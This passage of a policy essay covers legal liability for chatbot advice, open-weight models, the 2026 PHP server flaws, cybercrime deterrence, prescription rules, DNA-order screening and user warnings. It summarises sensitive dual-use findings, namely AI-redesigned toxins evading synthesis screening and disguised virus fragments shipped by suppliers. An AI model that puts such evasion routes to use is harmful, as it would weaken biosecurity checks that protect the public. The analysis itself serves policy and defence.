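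One reply is that access to bad advice is not much of a benefit. Dela Torre had lawyers, and the one she consulted gave her correct advice. Because of ChatGPT's help, she lost that lawyer and spent more than a year litigating a claim she had already settled. Easy drafting also harms opposing parties. Nippon can afford $300,000, but a self-represented tenant might face just as many filings from a landlord, and Forrest and Caravello expect that creditors and landlords may use AI to file many more cases.

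This reply is a strong argument against complete immunity, but it doesn't justify a ban. One unhappy litigant's case can't show that ChatGPT's legal help does more harm than good, especially since Nippon chose the case because it went badly. The objection is strongest against rules that punish a company for giving any tailored advice, and it hardly applies to rules against fake credentials. It applies partly to liability for careless design, which would make advice somewhat more expensive or more cautious. But a company could reduce its exposure by improving the product, for instance by having the chatbot check that the cases it cites exist.

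### Suing the maker of a downloaded model

Nearly all of these theories work better against a hosted service. OpenAI ran ChatGPT while Dela Torre was using it, received everything she typed, and could have cut her off. Nippon's claim that OpenAI knew about the settlement depends entirely on those facts. If she had run an open-weight model on her own computer, the developer would not have known she was using it. A court could still order the developer to stop helping her, but the developer would have no way to comply.

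Legislators have tended to make the same distinction. The original New York bill applied to anyone who "owns, operates or deploys" a chatbot and excluded developers that only license the technology to others, as Yolin notes. A business that built a legal chatbot on a downloaded model would have been liable, but the model's maker would not. Someone who downloads a model for her own use is its operator, so she might have nobody to sue.

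Product liability could in principle apply to the original developer, because a design defect is already in the model when the company releases it. The plaintiff would have to show that the harm came from the original model and not from someone else's later changes, and then collect damages from a developer that may be abroad or have no money. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption may not cover a company that releases weights as part of its business, but it probably covers a volunteer who removes a model's warnings and shares the result for free.

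## Which protections work whoever is using the AI?

Some protections work the same way no matter who is using the AI or where the model runs. Some protect whatever would be harmed, as when a company fixes a flaw in its servers or a court checks the citations in every brief. Others control something that the user needs and AI can't supply, such as a prescription drug or custom-made DNA. Both kinds work without anyone knowing which model the user has, so they keep working when people download one. Criminal law also applies to everyone, but it depends on the police finding the offender, usually after the harm has happened.

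### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70 percent of websites run on the programming language PHP. In August 2026 the security company Calif found two flaws in it that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. Calif found them through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026).

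*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a PHP developer noticed one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody found a way to exploit it at the time. The team then spent months unable to agree on a fix. One option would have broken older code, another would have made servers easier to knock offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of add-ons. With AI's help, Calif found a way to exploit the flaw that the developers had missed.

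The plan was to give the fix quietly to the largest hosting companies and publish it on 22 October. On 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers leaked onto social media, without technical details. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, brought the release forward by only a day because distributors who supply PHP to many users were still packaging the fix. That evening Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original.

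Japanese banks and many websites went offline to wait for the fix, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release.

The expected disaster did not happen. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation by 26 October, although one laboratory's decoy servers had received more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins, but only on decoys he had made easy to attack. The security firm Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that the flaws had played a part in an attack on a European government agency. By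 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits both preparation and luck for the lack of mass takeovers. The largest hosts got the fix early, the technical details mostly stayed secret, and the flaws were hard to exploit. That difficulty probably mattered more than the patching, because millions of servers remained unpatched and attackers did not take over large numbers of those either.

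Professional restraint also helped. According to the security analyst Sanabria, the publicly available attack programs did not work, while two companies with working ones, Calif and Trail of Bits, kept them private. SC Media UK reports that Trail of Bits' version worked on ordinary server set-ups. If either company had published its program, amateurs could have used it without understanding it. The patch protects a server regardless of who attacks it, but owners had time to install it partly because a few skilled people did not publish their programs.

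### Who stayed exposed

Small organisations can be amateurs at defence. A shop whose hosting company manages its server may have received the fix without doing anything, but an owner who runs a server alone had to work out whether it used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. InfoQ reports that operators spent release day on these questions.

Owners of servers running older versions of PHP had a harder job, because the PHP Foundation published ready-to-install fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5 but only source code for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, which it no longer supports. A week later, about 2.65 million servers still displayed 7.4 as their version, more than three times as many as displayed 8.2 (Blanco, 2026, *2,6 millones de hosts todavía corren PHP 7.4 sin soporte*). The true number running 7.4 is higher, because many servers don't display their version. But some of the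 2.65 million may be safe, since two suppliers of hosting software made their own fixes for older versions.

A filter in front of the server can protect an owner who can't update at once. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company's filter against the attack was running 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official fix came out. However, CrowdSec sells such filters, and many of the requests its filter blocked would probably have failed anyway.

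One update is not enough, either. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a later flaw that reopened the same route into servers.

### Old advice for small organisations

In the summer of 2026 the Five Eyes security agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models can break into networks on their own, and that assumptions about risk can go out of date "in months, not years". They told organisations, for example, to connect fewer systems to the internet and to use AI to find flaws and spot unusual activity sooner. Schneier points out that experts had been giving the same advice for years, if not decades, and that the agencies themselves called it more urgent but not new.

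One reader replied to Schneier that a huge increase in unskilled attackers doesn't matter, because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. That is roughly true when attackers rely on a known flaw, which an owner has either fixed or not. It is less true of fraudulent emails, since a thousand attempts are more likely than one to reach an employee who is tired or distracted. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described in November used known weaknesses, so the reader's point mostly holds for them.

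It is difficult to get small organisations to adopt basic security protections. Britain has a certification scheme, Cyber Essentials, that requires five basic protections and the installation of serious security updates within 14 days. In the government's 2025 survey, only 3 percent of businesses said they followed it. The government says certified organisations make 92 percent fewer claims on their cyber insurance, but careful organisations are more likely to get certified, so the scheme probably accounts for only part of that difference.

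It is cheaper to fix software before it reaches amateur users. Clive Robinson, another of Schneier's readers, notes that a developer can spread the cost of an AI security check across all its customers, while an organisation defending itself pays all of it. Free software such as PHP has no paying customers to share the cost. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports with about the same number of contributors. Funding a few developers there would protect millions of site owners who will never read the agencies' advice.

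### Does criminal law deter amateurs?

Laws against computer crime apply to everyone within a country's jurisdiction. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids breaking into a computer, whether the intruder is a professional, a student or someone using an AI agent. These laws therefore cover nearly all deliberate attacks, but they do little about carelessness, because most of the offences require intent. A litigant who trusted a fake citation has committed no computer crime, and neither has someone whose home-made app leaked its users' data.

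The law can apply to deepfakes in the same way, whatever model made them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't cover images that someone makes and keeps private.

Whether such laws deter people depends mainly on the chance of getting caught. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that this chance matters much more than the length of the sentence. It is low for computer crime. In 2018 the American think tank Third Way estimated that there were about three arrests for every 1,000 incidents reported to the FBI, and many victims never report.

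An individual attacker's risk is higher than that, because one arrest can account for many incidents and the risk adds up with each break-in. If each break-in carried an independent 0.3 percent risk of arrest, someone who broke into 14 organisations would face a risk of about 4 percent, and someone who broke into 90 would face about 24 percent. AI lets people attack more targets, so it may also get more of them caught. Amateurs are also bad at hiding, as the man in Addis Ababa showed, but a high risk doesn't deter a beginner who doesn't know about it.

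The best evidence that information can help comes from "booters", websites that customers pay to knock someone else offline. Like amateurs with AI agents, these customers need no skill. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that using them was illegal. Collier and colleagues at the University of Cambridge found that attacks in Britain stopped growing during the campaign while those in the United States kept rising. Prison sentences for individual offenders had only brief effects. The study compared two countries without randomly assigning the adverts, so something else may have held the British figure down. Still, AI companies could cheaply show a similar notice to users whose hacking requests they block.

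Many of the people such a notice would have to reach are young. The average age of suspects in the agency's cybercrime cases in 2015 was 17. Courts usually punish minors less severely than adults, and teenagers may not realise that an online prank is a crime. The agency's Cyber Choices programme tries to steer them towards legal work in security. Arrests still matter, as in the Japanese schoolboy's case, but a warning before the first attack could prevent both the attack and the arrest.

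Offenders abroad are harder to deter. The Seoul police could arrest their suspects because the suspects were in South Korea, but Russia doesn't extradite its citizens. International agreements seem to help where governments cooperate. Hui, Kim and Wang (2017) studied attacks that flood websites with traffic, using records from 106 countries. Enforcing the main treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention, reduced attacks by at least 11.8 percent, but not in countries that had opted out of its rules on cooperation. Some attacks moved to countries that did not enforce the treaty. The data are from 2004 to 2008, long before AI agents, but attackers can still choose targets in countries whose police are unlikely to pursue them.

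Tougher enforcement can also frighten people who look for flaws in order to report them. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The policy applies based on what someone did and doesn't require a credential, so it can protect honest amateurs too.

### Prescriptions and pharmacists

AI doesn't help a patient get round prescription rules, because the patient needs the drug as well as the advice. In the United States and Europe, these rules cover most antibiotics. American pharmacists must also refuse to fill a prescription for a controlled drug, such as an opioid, if they know the prescription has no legitimate medical purpose.

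Prescription rules don't cover everything that can hurt someone. The man who ate sodium bromide bought it online as a chemical, so no pharmacist was involved. The rules also don't protect someone whom a chatbot persuades to stop taking a medicine or to stay home with chest pain. And people can get round them by buying drugs online. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, which represents American regulators, has repeatedly found that about 95 percent of the prescription-drug websites it reviews operate illegally.

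A barrier that people can easily get round may still save lives. In 1998 Britain limited the number of paracetamol (acetaminophen) tablets in a pack. Anyone could buy more at a second shop, but Hawton and colleagues estimated in 2013 that England and Wales had 765 fewer deaths from paracetamol poisoning over 11 years than expected from earlier trends, a reduction of 43 percent. Other changes may have contributed, but a little inconvenience seems to stop many people who are acting on impulse.

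AI may also weaken the prescription rule by replacing the doctor who approves the prescription. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews common prescriptions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the software can approve them alone. The danger is limited because patients must already have a prescription and the trial excludes drugs for pain and attention disorders. But if software could write new prescriptions based on patients' accounts of their symptoms, patients could use another chatbot to work out what to say to get the drug they want.

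### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus from its genetic code usually needs DNA, and few people can make long pieces themselves. Companies sell it to order, and careful ones compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This screening works the same way whether the sequence came from a textbook, a hosted model or a downloaded one.

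Many gene synthesis companies screen orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to do so, and the group estimates that they make up about 80 percent of the market. A customer they refuse can try companies outside the group.

| Where | Rule | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2024 framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen | A May 2025 order told officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline |
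| Britain | Guidance for sellers and customers, October 2024 | Voluntary |
| European Union | Mandatory screening in the proposed Biotech Act | The Commission proposed it in December 2025 |

No federal law required American companies to screen every order when 2026 began.

Screening also misses disguised orders. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped the DNA. The fragments were harmless separately, and turning them into a virus would take laboratory skills that most amateurs lack. The test suggests that for a determined customer, lacking those skills is a bigger obstacle than screening.

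AI can also redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the known one. Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, showed in *Science* in 2025 that such designs often got past screening software. After its suppliers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Once a company installs an update like this, it applies to every later order. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench are a more lasting gap, because their owners don't have to order DNA from anyone. To close that gap, manufacturers have to check who buys the machines and build in screening for every sequence.

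Customer checks again treat professionals and amateurs differently. Many DNA suppliers sell only to universities, companies and other institutions, which shuts out hobby biologists with harmless projects. That seems too strict for ordinary DNA, but it is reasonable for the sequences of dangerous viruses, since hardly anyone outside an institution has a good reason to want them.

### Do warnings make people check?

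None of these barriers helps someone who can act on a wrong answer without obtaining a drug, chemical or DNA, such as by using a fake citation or following advice to wait for a pain to pass. That person has to notice that the answer may be wrong. Several trials have tested whether warnings or lessons help, and the results were mostly discouraging.

Puppart and Aru (2025) gave randomly chosen high school students a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles using ChatGPT's suggestions, and half of the suggestions were wrong. The students accepted 52.1 percent of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not significantly reduce that rate, and students who had read it rejected more of the correct suggestions than the others did.

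Bo and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in a study of 400 adults. They tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and answers that left users to draw the conclusion themselves. These measures reduced blind trust but generally did not make people better at judging when to trust the AI. A general warning gives people a reason to doubt every answer but doesn't identify the wrong ones.

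Expressing doubt in the answer itself worked better in a trial by Kim and colleagues (2024), who asked 404 people medical questions, with or without help from an imitation AI search engine. When the AI began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. An impersonal phrase such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. For this to help with real chatbots, they would have to sound unsure mainly when they are likely to be wrong, because hedging every answer would be little better than a printed disclaimer.

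No published trial seems to have tested whether a warning makes self-represented litigants look up their citations or people with real symptoms call a doctor. Results from puzzles and imagined questions may not predict what these people do, because someone with a case or their health at stake has more reason to check. But a warning alone doesn't show them how to check.

Products can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had some participants make their own choice first, and others wait or click before the AI's suggestion appeared. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most, though they may need the help least. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company competing for users has little reason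 to adopt them voluntarily.
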